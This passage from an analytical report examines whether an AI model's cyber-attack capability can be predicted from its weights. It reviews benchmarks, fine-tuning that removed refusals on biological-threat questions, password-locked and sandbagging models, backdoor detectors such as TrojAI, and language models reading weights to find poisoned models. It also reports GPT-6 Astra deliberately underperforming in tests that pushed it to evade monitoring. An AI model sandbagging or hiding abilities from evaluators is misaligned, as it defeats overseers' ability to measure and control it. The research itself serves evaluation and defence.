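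Newer models generally made better use of large budgets than older ones in the same scaffold, so the weights account for some of the difference. To predict cyber capability, an inspector would have to determine how success grows with the budget, where it stops growing, and whether the model does better with one long attempt or several short ones, as well as the model's general level of skill.

Some differences in capability also come from the weights, and no budget in these tests made up for them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. A rival that had copied one of these models would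 want to know whether it could solve the range, and AISI found that out by running the models.

### How small differences grow over 32 steps

A calculation explains why budgets and modest improvements have such large effects on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then p<sup>32</sup>, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts finishes is 1 − (1 − p<sup>32</sup>)<sup>10</sup>.

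| Success rate per step | One attempt finishes | At least one of ten finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% | 29.5% |
| 0.95 | 19.4% | 88.4% |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | over 99.99% |

A model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps and one that succeeds at 95 per cent would look similar in a test of single skills, but the second is more than five times as likely to finish the whole attack. This fits evaluations by the company Irregular, whose *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors.

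A larger token budget can also raise the success rate per step. If the agent notices when a step has failed and has enough tokens to try again, a step with a 0.90 chance of success has a 1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.99 chance over two tries. One retry per step would move a model from the top row of the table to the bottom row, raising its chance of finishing from 3.4 per cent to 72.5 per cent with no change to its weights.

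After the April test, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (another saved copy of the model's weights), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. In the simple calculation, 3 in 10 corresponds to a success rate of 0.963 per step, and 6 in 10 to 0.984. To tell the two checkpoints apart by reading the weights without running them, someone would need to estimate the success rate per step to within about a percentage point.

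With only ten attempts, the difference could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead about 13 per cent of the time. Better evidence of a real improvement comes from a second range, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one never finished.

Real attacks do not follow the calculation exactly. In April, three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts finished all 32 steps and the average was 22, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. If every step were equally risky, they would have averaged only about 12. The failures seem to have come later in the chain, at steps that were harder than the rest. This makes capability even harder to read from the weights, because knowing the model's average reliability would not be enough. The result depends on whether the model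 can get past a few particular obstacles in the target network.

### Further training

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them by further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to find out how dangerous an adversary could make gpt-oss-120b in this way, before the company released its weights in August 2025. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. For the cyber part, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a terminal and a web browser. They then tested it on professional-level challenges it had not trained on and on five small cyber ranges.

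The training raised scores on the professional challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. No version of the model beat OpenAI's o3. Every model scored zero on the cyber ranges unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting the model choose the best of several next actions. None of the additional methods raised scores by more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level of cyber risk, even after this training.

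Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from their results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to reach a 75 per cent chance of solving it. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code on its own machines. On live systems, so many attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay unnoticed.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that 33 examples were enough for a visible improvement. The results probably differ because Wei and colleagues trained and tested on similar, easy tasks, while Wallace and colleagues tested on much harder ones, and because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent. Most of the remaining failures were general ones, such as using time poorly or giving up too early on a promising approach, and training on a few hundred security puzzles did not fix them. Barnett and Thiergart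 guessed that later models would depend less on outside help. That holds up fairly well here, but not for token budgets, where newer models gain more than older ones.

OpenAI's result is evidence that extra effort sometimes reveals very little additional capability, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined state could do. Wallace and colleagues point out that their scaffold was simple and their training set was small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Other researchers had already improved performance with scaffolds that divide the work among several agents. Models have also become much stronger since August 2025.

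Fine-tuning had a far larger effect on tasks the model could already do but refused. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. After training that rewarded compliance and added biological material, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities. Cyber training could not raise scores in this way because the original model never refused the cyber tasks.

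An inspector predicting capability from the released file would also have to account for the models that someone could cheaply make from it with further training. In the biology case, those models scored very differently.

### Abilities that a model does not show

Researchers have also trained models to act as though they lack an ability, without visibly refusing. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They used the password to measure each model's full ability, then tested how much of it an evaluator could recover without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it fully. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, often worked too.

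Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why this could be too optimistic. Reinforcement learning can reward a hidden ability only if the model occasionally shows it, and a password-locked model may do so more often than a model whose ability is hidden for some other reason. Their experiments also covered only abilities that a prompt could bring out, and no one tried to make the model resist an auditor's fine-tuning. An owner who expected a rival to obtain the weights might try to do so. The results also depended on how well the researchers had locked the model.

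*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by adding random noise to a model's internals. The noise consistently improved the scores of models that had been instructed to do badly, whereas one would expect it to make a competent model worse. A score that rises under noise is therefore a warning that the model has been holding back. Although the method alters the model's internals, the warning comes from comparing test scores, so someone still has to run the model.

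Deliberate underperformance has now also been reported in a model that researchers had not altered to underperform. In September 2026, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes underperformed on purpose in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

A rival with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model, add noise and compare the results. All of these techniques work by running the model again.

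### Tests give only a lower bound

Running a model gives only a lower bound on what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing cannot supply an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Anyone who had relied on GPT-4 Turbo's first score of 5 per cent would have badly underestimated the model. A critic could therefore say that testing has the same defect as reading the weights, since neither can show that a model is harmless.

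The defect is real, but the two methods fail differently. A test directly observes the performance that the rival wants to know about. If a model finishes a 32-step attack, no later discovery about its weights will change the fact that it can. When a test is wrong for lack of effort or budget, it underestimates the model's capability. A reading of the weights would be indirect, because it would depend on an established link between some pattern in the numbers and success at cyber tasks. Researchers could establish that link only by running many models and recording how well they did.

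Testers can also check how far their score may be from the model's ceiling. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, then publish the evidence that it has stopped. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve for the same reason. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the model can do more than its score shows. A flat curve is some evidence of a ceiling, but only for that scaffold, and the curve might start rising again with a better one. The gpt-oss study went further by trying several kinds of improvement. The gains were small, which makes a large amount of untapped capability in that model less likely but doesn't rule it out.

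Imprecision is a separate problem, which more runs can reduce. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. In the simple calculation for 32 steps, this corresponds to a per-step success rate between 0.92 and 0.99, which covers most of the range in the table. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the range to between about 21 and 40 per cent. No one yet offers an inspector a similar way to make an estimate from a weights file more precise.

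A rival state may also have the weights without the rest of the system. The American consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models as autonomous attackers in 2026, and *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its report, concludes that the unit of cyber risk is increasingly the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. The rival can build its own scaffold and measure what the model does in it, but the owner may have a better scaffold, or a fine-tuned version of the model that never left its servers. The rival's score is then a lower bound on what the owner can do, and the gap depends on software the rival has never seen.

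## Experiments that predict properties from weights with statistics or trained readers

Trained weights are far from random, and researchers have extracted information from them without running the model. They have predicted the accuracy of small networks, ranked published models by quality and identified many networks with backdoors. In most cases, they started with similar networks whose properties they already knew. Whether the same approach could work for cyber skill depends on what these methods detect in the weights.

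### Predicting accuracy from 56 numbers

For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four standard datasets. Every network had the same architecture and 4,970 weights. They randomly varied the training settings, such as the learning rate, so some networks learned well and many learned nothing.

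They reduced each network to 56 numbers. For each of its four layers, they took the weights and the biases separately and recorded seven statistics: the mean, the variance, the smallest and largest values, the median and the two quartiles. They then fitted a predictor of accuracy on half of the networks and tried it on the other half. It never saw an image. They scored it by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

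so 0 means no better than a constant guess and 1 means perfect. The scores ranged from 0.984 to 0.993. At 0.984, the typical error is √0.016, or about an eighth, of the error from guessing the average every time. A predictor that used all 4,970 weights did slightly worse than the one with 56 statistics.

Some of this success probably comes from spotting networks whose training had failed. Among the object-recognition networks trained with two of the usual algorithms, the largest final-layer bias was below 0.1 in every network that had learned almost nothing and above 0.1 in all the others.

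Unterthiner and colleagues also tested their predictors on networks trained on a different dataset. The predicted accuracies were often wrong, but the ranking largely held. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, ranged from 0.60 to 0.80. This means that 80 to 90 per cent of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On larger networks with a different architecture, τ against test accuracy fell to between 0.28 and 0.59, or 64 to 80 per cent of pairs in the right order.

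### Ranking models by the spectrum of their matrices

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, analysed hundreds of published models with a tool called WeightWatcher, which needs no training or test data. For each weight matrix W with N rows, it computes the eigenvalues of X = W<sup>T</sup>W/N. These eigenvalues, called the matrix's spectrum, measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In trained networks a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as a power law, λ<sup>−α</sup>. Eigenvalues ten times as large are a hundred times as rare if α is 2, and ten thousand times as rare if α is 4.

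The theory behind the tool predicts that good models have small values of α, usually between 2 and 4, and that values well above 6 indicate poor training. To compare whole models, Martin and colleagues multiplied each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaged the results. In one family of 19 image classifiers, this score ranked about 95 per cent of model pairs correctly by accuracy.

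The method is weaker when it compares models of different kinds. Martin and colleagues advise caution across very different architectures, because the way α varies from layer to layer depends on the design. They also found that the scores ranked two of OpenAI's early language models in the wrong order. GPT and GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but GPT2-small was trained on more and better text and is clearly the better model. Lower scores should mean better models, yet GPT scored 7.0 and GPT2-small 9.6. Martin and colleagues could see the problem from α alone, because many of GPT's layers had unusually large values, but they already knew which model was worse.

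Developers still use WeightWatcher. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on an 11-billion-parameter language model, describes running it on successive checkpoints to help decide how to adjust the training. The tool is well suited to this because the checkpoints share an architecture and differ only in how far their training has gone.

### Why these scores do not measure a named skill

A small example shows how little these statistics depend on what a network has learned. Suppose the last layer of a classifier receives (1, 0) for a picture of a cat and (0, 1) for a dog. Its weight matrix has one row per answer, with "cat" first:

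| | Original | Rows swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for "cat" | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weights for "dog" | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Scores for a cat picture (cat, dog) | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Scores for a dog picture (cat, dog) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |

Both matrices contain the numbers 3, 1, 0 and 0, so their means, variances and quartiles are equal. W<sup>T</sup>W is the same for both, with 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the eigenvalues are equal too. The 56 statistics and the WeightWatcher score are therefore the same for a perfect classifier and one that is always wrong.

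The statistics work in practice because training does not produce the second network. They measure how well training has gone, and the researchers already know what the networks were trained to do. For a frontier language model, such a score might confirm that the developer trained it well, which a rival would already assume. The rival would still not know whether the model is better at finding software flaws or at translating poetry.

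One could try to get round this by fitting a predictor to cyber scores instead of image accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues fitted each predictor to about 15,000 networks with known accuracies and the same architecture, but Booz Allen's comparison of autonomous attackers covered only 18 models.

### Classifiers that look for backdoors

Finding a backdoor is closer to what a rival state needs, because a backdoor is a particular hidden behaviour. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It began in 2020 and held a series of competitions in which teams received networks labelled as backdoored or clean, built a detector, and submitted it for testing on networks they had not seen.

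The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) explains one way a backdoor can detectably change a model's weights. If an image classifier has to give a certain answer whenever the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture, it must accept a much wider range of evidence for that answer than for any other. In many common architectures, the row for that answer in the last weight matrix accumulates unusually large positive weights, and a simple outlier test on the row sums can find it.

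The marks are usually less obvious. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the overall weight sizes of backdoored and clean networks overlapped almost completely in the networks they checked, although one might expect backdoored networks to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A standard classifier given the weight size of each layer separately identified which networks were backdoored with 64 per cent accuracy, so the sizes did contain some information.

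Huster and colleagues' main method searches all the weights for the thousand whose values best separate the clean networks from the backdoored ones in the training set, then fits a weighted sum of them. They used the same method in every round, while most of their competitors adapted theirs to each round.

| TrojAI round | What the networks do | Huster and colleagues (AUROC) | Best other method (AUROC) |
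|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Detect objects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Recognise images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Detect objects | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Choose actions in a simulation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answer questions about text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Choose actions in a simulation | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the training and test sets had different triggers and different mixes of networks, and the method did little better than guessing. Only one team's technique scored above 0.8, and it reconstructed the trigger, which requires running the network.

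The method generally needed about 50 labelled networks of the same architecture. In one round of text tasks, it also did worse on larger language models than on smaller ones, perhaps because a network with spare capacity can take on a backdoor without much change to the rest of the network. Reese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about TrojAI as a whole. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with reference sets, but it became much less effective on large, complex ones. Reconstructing triggers was slower but arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

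*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically how well detectors work on kinds of backdoor they weren't trained on. It compared a new detector with two earlier ones, all of which read only the weights, using language-model adapters from a public library of 13,300. On the kinds of backdoor it was trained on, the new detector had an AUROC of 0.999. When each detector was trained on one kind of backdoor and tested on three others, the new one averaged 0.87, one earlier detector 0.82, and the other 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

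Training on several kinds at once helped, but not always. The new detector's AUROC was only 0.64 on one unfamiliar kind of backdoor and 0.26 on adapters made by an unfamiliar training method. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing its ratings would have given 0.74, but a user who did not already know which adapters were backdoored would have had no reason to reverse them.

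A detector of cyber skill could fail in the same way. If it were fitted to this year's models and developers trained next year's models differently, its scores could be wrong without any warning.

### Weight Oracles

Kabra and colleagues tried to avoid relying on known backdoors by training a language model to read weights. Part of their motive was that testing can't trigger some backdoors, though their experiments used simpler ones. The reader was Qwen 2.5 3B, an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters. The targets were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each, trained to sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes.

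The reader received the weights as vectors rather than text. A small trained component converted each row of a target's weight matrices into a vector as long as the reader's word vectors, and added a tag for the matrix the row came from. Each training step used a different target, so the reader could not memorise any of them.

In the first phase, Kabra and colleagues tested whether the reader could work out a target's output for a given input. The basic operation in a neural network is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. In a simplified exercise on random numbers, the reader stayed at about 10 per cent accuracy, which is chance level, for around 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92 per cent. But when it had to reproduce a whole feedforward block in one pass, it got stuck at 45 per cent. It had learned a shortcut instead of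 the calculation. Kabra and colleagues found that a score of 45 per cent is possible without using the block's weights, because the block's input passes straight through to its output and already contains part of the answer.

They solved the problem by having the reader handle one weight matrix at a time, in five separate passes, while ordinary code did the remaining steps and passed the intermediate results along. With this arrangement, the reader predicted the outputs of unseen targets with 99 per cent accuracy.

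This shows that a language model can extract exact information from weights. But it doesn't avoid running the target model, because the reader started from a particular input and went through the target's calculation step by step. It also took five passes through a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate one pass through a network of 2,000 parameters.

The second phase was static inspection. Kabra and colleagues trained the reader to answer 17 questions about a target's weights, such as whether some units were dead or whether one pathway dominated the rest. The training targets included normal networks and networks with ten kinds of deliberate, harmless defect, but none with a backdoor. They then gave the reader 100 new networks, half of them with backdoors, and combined its answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score.

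The trained reader's AUROC was 0.93 on one kind of backdoor and 0.81 across a mixture of four kinds, including one trained to look normal to simple detectors. Within the mixture, its AUROC on the separate kinds ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. A hand-made statistic did better than the reader on the kind of backdoor it suited, with 0.93 against 0.89, but on another kind it scored 0.45 against the reader's 0.77. The reader was therefore a better choice when the kind of backdoor is not known in advance.

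It would still raise too many false alarms for general use. At the setting that caught 94 per cent of backdoors of the first kind, it flagged 20 per cent of clean networks. If 10 networks in 1,000 had backdoors, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag 198 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real.

The simulation training from the first phase made detection worse overall in the second, with an AUROC of 0.73 instead of 0.81, although Kabra and colleagues had expected it to help. The training helped on questions about the pathways that the reader had learned to compute and hurt on most others. They concluded that the reader detects statistical signs that tend to accompany a backdoor, rather than its mechanism. They did not check whether a much smaller detector, trained on the same harmless defects, would have done as well as a language model.

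The biggest open problem is size, since Kimi K3 has 1.4 billion times as many parameters as one of these targets. Kabra and colleagues estimate that feeding whole weight matrices to a language model takes too much compute beyond a few million parameters. Nobody knows whether compressing the weights first would preserve the signs. Han and colleagues list scaling to large models among the field's open questions. Researchers have also given weights to general-purpose language models not specially trained to read them.

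### Reading a difference instead of a whole model

It is easier to read what fine-tuning has changed than to read a whole model. Take the XOR network with its nine numbers. Changing one weight from −2 to −1 turned it into an ordinary "or". Subtracting the old file from the new one gives

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0

and the change is obvious. Most of the numbers cancel, and the remaining one points to the place that matters.

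The subtraction works because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the hidden units stay in the same order. Separately trained networks may have their units in any order, and subtracting one from the other would give nonsense. On networks trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues found that their method often failed until they sorted the numbers within each matrix to remove the effect of order. For one set of digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On fine-tuned networks, sorting usually made things slightly worse, because the positions contained useful information. Subtracting the common base model raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15.

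A difference can also be compact. Many adapters store the change to a matrix as a product of two thin matrices. In the simplest case, these are a single column and a single row, so the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Pitzalis and colleagues could therefore describe each adapter with a short list of features.

But a reader can't tell from the eighth number going up by one that XOR became "or" without the rest of the network. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the fine-tuned model itself as the reader, with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a base model. Each was trained to bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only if the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained one additional adapter on 4,660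 of these versions. When attached to any of them, the adapter was supposed to make the model correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

Goel and colleagues tested the adapter on the 100 versions they had held back, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For one base model with 4 billion parameters, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the fine-tuned model was asked the same question without it. The secret code was absent in both cases, so the adapter brought out something that ordinary questions did not. It also worked for unfamiliar types of trigger. In a second experiment, each version had learned from 100 invented news stories about one event, and another adapter had to produce the headline. Its answers averaged 4.22.

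The method failed in two ways that matter for reading capabilities. First, the adapter trained on topics was useless for headlines, averaging 1.25, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. Second, when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it found none of the 100 codes for any of the five base models. They suspect that working out which input triggers a behaviour is harder than working out the behaviour. For example, a program that checks a password can store a scrambled version of it, so a reader could see what the program does after a correct password but be unable to work out the password.

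Diff Interpretation Tuning has to run the fine-tuned model with the adapter attached to answer the question, so it is not static inspection. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter draws mainly on the changed weights or on the activations they produce. The method requires white-box access, and anyone who can use it can also run ordinary tests on the model.

### Could a cyber-specialised fine-tune be recognised?

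None of these studies tried to recognise a model fine-tuned for hacking. TrojAI had a cybersecurity round, but the task was again to find backdoors, in small networks that process PDF files. The results on topics suggest that part of the problem is solvable. If someone made a few thousand fine-tuned versions of a base model, some with security material and some with other subjects, a trained adapter could plausibly learn to report "software exploitation" for a version it had not seen. The failure to transfer between topics and headlines suggests that the training versions would have to closely resemble the model being examined.

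Recognising what a model was trained on would not reveal how much the training had improved it. Training on security puzzles noticeably improved Wei and colleagues' small model but did little for gpt-oss. A reader that correctly identified the subject in both cases would have missed this difference, which is what a rival cares about.

Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning many versions of a model on varying amounts and kinds of security material, measuring each version's gain with a fixed scaffold and budget, and checking whether a reader could predict the gain for versions it had not seen. A fair test would compare the reader's predictions with guesses based only on the amount of training material. At Wei and colleagues' limit of $36 of computing per fine-tune, producing 4,660 versions of a small model would cost under $170,000, not counting the tests. A government could afford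 that. For a frontier model, both the training and the tests would cost far more.

Even a reader that passed this test would detect only a change from the base model. The rival would also need the base model's weights. These are easy to get if the owner started from a public open-weight model, but may be missing if the owner trained its own and the rival copied only the finished file. The rival would still have to run the base model to find out how good it was at hacking before fine-tuning.

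## Experiments in which language models read other networks' weights

Kabra and colleagues had to train their reader specifically to read weights, and it read networks of only about 2,000 weights. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could read larger, though still small, networks without special training. They gave it each network's weights as text and asked what the network did. Within two weeks, several other groups had repeated or extended the experiments, often with more runs and stricter controls.

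### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

Takehi and colleagues trained four networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, an Atari game from 1981 in which a chicken crosses a road. Each game takes place on a 10 × 10 grid. Every cell feeds the network five inputs: one each for the player's piece, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. That makes 500 inputs, and the total of 17,253 weights fits two hidden layers of 32 units and five outputs:

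(500 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 5 + 5) = 16,032 + 1,056 + 165 = 17,253

About 93 per cent of the numbers therefore connect the board to the first hidden layer. The prompt given to Astra explained what each input stood for. According to Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, it included the question "Which game was it trained on?" and allowed only one reply, with no code or calculator. Astra named all four games and was 99 per cent confident about Breakout.

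Astra also named the shape that each of three image-generating networks draws: a circle, a square or a triangle. It sketched the shapes as outlines, although the networks produce filled ones. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the last layer of such a network connects hidden units to pixels, so its weights are already close to a picture of the shape.

Astra could use Python to study larger networks. Takehi and colleagues gave it three small language models of 7.2 million weights, without the layers that turn text into vectors and back. Astra correctly identified the language each model had learned (Python code, romanised Japanese or English) in six attempts out of six, though Maier notes that its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. It did better at finding copying heads, the parts of the attention step that copy earlier text forward. In all three models, its list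 matched the heads that measurements had identified, with no false entries. Astra found them by multiplying weight matrices together, a method interpretability researchers had already published.

Takehi and colleagues also tested whether Astra could identify a model's behaviour from its weights, which is closer to what a rival state would want to know. They gave it pairs of fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M, which has 270 million parameters. One version in each pair was sycophantic, tending to agree with users whether or not they were right. Astra could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the models, and it failed in all four attempts to identify the sycophantic version. When it could also run up to 16 texts through the models and see the attention patterns, though not the replies, it chose correctly for all three pairs. Maier notes that guessing would get all three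 right one time in eight. Attention patterns are activations, so the second test was not static inspection.

### What Astra read without code

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Takehi and colleagues present two techniques as one: reading weights directly and writing programs to analyze them. Only three of their experiments gave Astra the raw numbers as text, with no code and no way to run the network, and those networks had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote Python programs to analyze the weights, as a human engineer would. Honnibal accepts that this takes skill and that models from a year or two earlier would have failed, but he denies that success with one technique is evidence of ability with the other.

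Both techniques are static inspection as long as nothing runs the network, so a rival could use either. But their successes had been limited. Direct reading had worked on networks of at most 172,000 weights. Code had succeeded on two narrow questions about models of 7.2 million weights and failed on a question about behaviour at 270 million.

The result that drew most attention was Astra's edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Chinese language model. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. While working, Astra could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and the edit stopped most of these loops. According to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, the edit amounts to activation steering,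 an existing technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. Astra worked out the direction from short example texts it had written, not from the weights alone.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the exercise with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and raised the score from 6.7 to as much as 58.1 per cent. The low starting score was mostly due to the looping, much as the released gpt-oss had scored zero on questions it declined to answer. About a third of the gain came from a change equivalent to drawing words more randomly, which anyone can do in the settings without touching the weights. Editing is also unreliable. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra ended up keeping the original weights in six of 16 runs.

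### The first layer as a picture of the board

The game experiment needs less insight than it seems to. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, took the 32 weights that lead out of each input and combined them into a single size:

size of input *i* = √(w<sub>i1</sub>² + w<sub>i2</sub>² + … + w<sub>i32</sub>²)

Three lines of Python turn the 500 sizes into five 10 × 10 maps, one for each kind of object. In Breakout, the player's map has a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. Another game's map shows the Pac-Man maze. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from the maps.

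The maps look like this because each training step changes the weight from input *i* to hidden unit *j* in proportion to x<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>j</sub>, where x<sub>i</sub> is the input's value and δ<sub>j</sub> measures how much the hidden unit contributed to the error. If the paddle never enters a cell, x<sub>i</sub> is always 0 for that cell and the weight keeps its small starting value. Large weights therefore mark the places where something appeared during training.

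In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, first repeated the original experiment. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 cases out of 12. Both did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, so the models must have been using the weights, not guessing from the prompt.

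The group then trained networks on three games of its own. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. In another, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. In the third, a shooting game, the player stays on the middle row and uses "up" and "down" to fire at targets above and below.

Astra recovered the layout of each game in every run. It found Whac-A-Mole's nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the holes, and Astra found those six. But it mostly missed the rules. It thought the player collected a mole by stepping on it, never noticed that the spaceship fired the bullets, and called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. In one of its three answers on the shooting game, Astra correctly inferred, with 64 per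 cent confidence, that "up" and "down" must do something other than move, since the player never left the middle row. Goworek and colleagues conclude that weight reading gives a useful first look at a small network but cannot yet show what a trained model will do.

Kundu's networks played Atari games without a picture, using only the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which have no spatial arrangement. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, and always got at least one of the four games wrong. Public guides list which byte holds which object's position, so Claude may have relied on something it had learned about the console. There is also evidence that the newest models are unusually good at recovering pictures from lists of numbers. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave Astra the raw colour values of an image but not its width, and Astra correctly guessed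 that the image was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

### Networks that a model can read completely

Takehi and colleagues had also asked Astra to write networks from scratch, and Goworek and colleagues repeated this for the game Breakout. They then gave the finished file to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a fresh session of Astra, and asked each to translate it into Python code without running the network. Each model took a few minutes. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. In a further test, both models succeeded without being told anything about the game.

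A translation this complete would give an inspector an upper bound on a network's skill, because it accounts for everything the network does. But this one depended on how the network was made. Astra had worked out a strategy (predict where the ball will land, then move the paddle there) and turned it into weights that act as on-off switches. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. A network trained in the usual way on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small. No one has translated a trained network of this size so completely, and a rival's frontier model would be a trained network.

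Even the perfect translation did not directly contain the network's score. Goworek and colleagues had the program play 1,000 games to learn that it averaged 502.9 points. The equivalent step in cyber work is running the model on tasks.

### Poisoned models and malicious adapters

Goworek and colleagues also tested auditing, a use that Takehi and colleagues had suggested but not tried. They trained language models with 190 million weights, some of them on data poisoned to plant a backdoor. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra received one clean model and one poisoned model as text files and had to say which was which. It could open the files but not run code.

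In a harder version, the group made adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two gave the model a harmless personality, such as one that explains everything as if to a child. Two malicious ones made it lie constantly or run a scam. Others contained a backdoor.

| Astra had to pick out | Correct answers | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
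| A model poisoned by further training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| A malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | 73% |

The 1 per cent figure overstates the evidence. It treats the 32 answers as independent, but the two harmless and two malicious adapters made only four different pairs.

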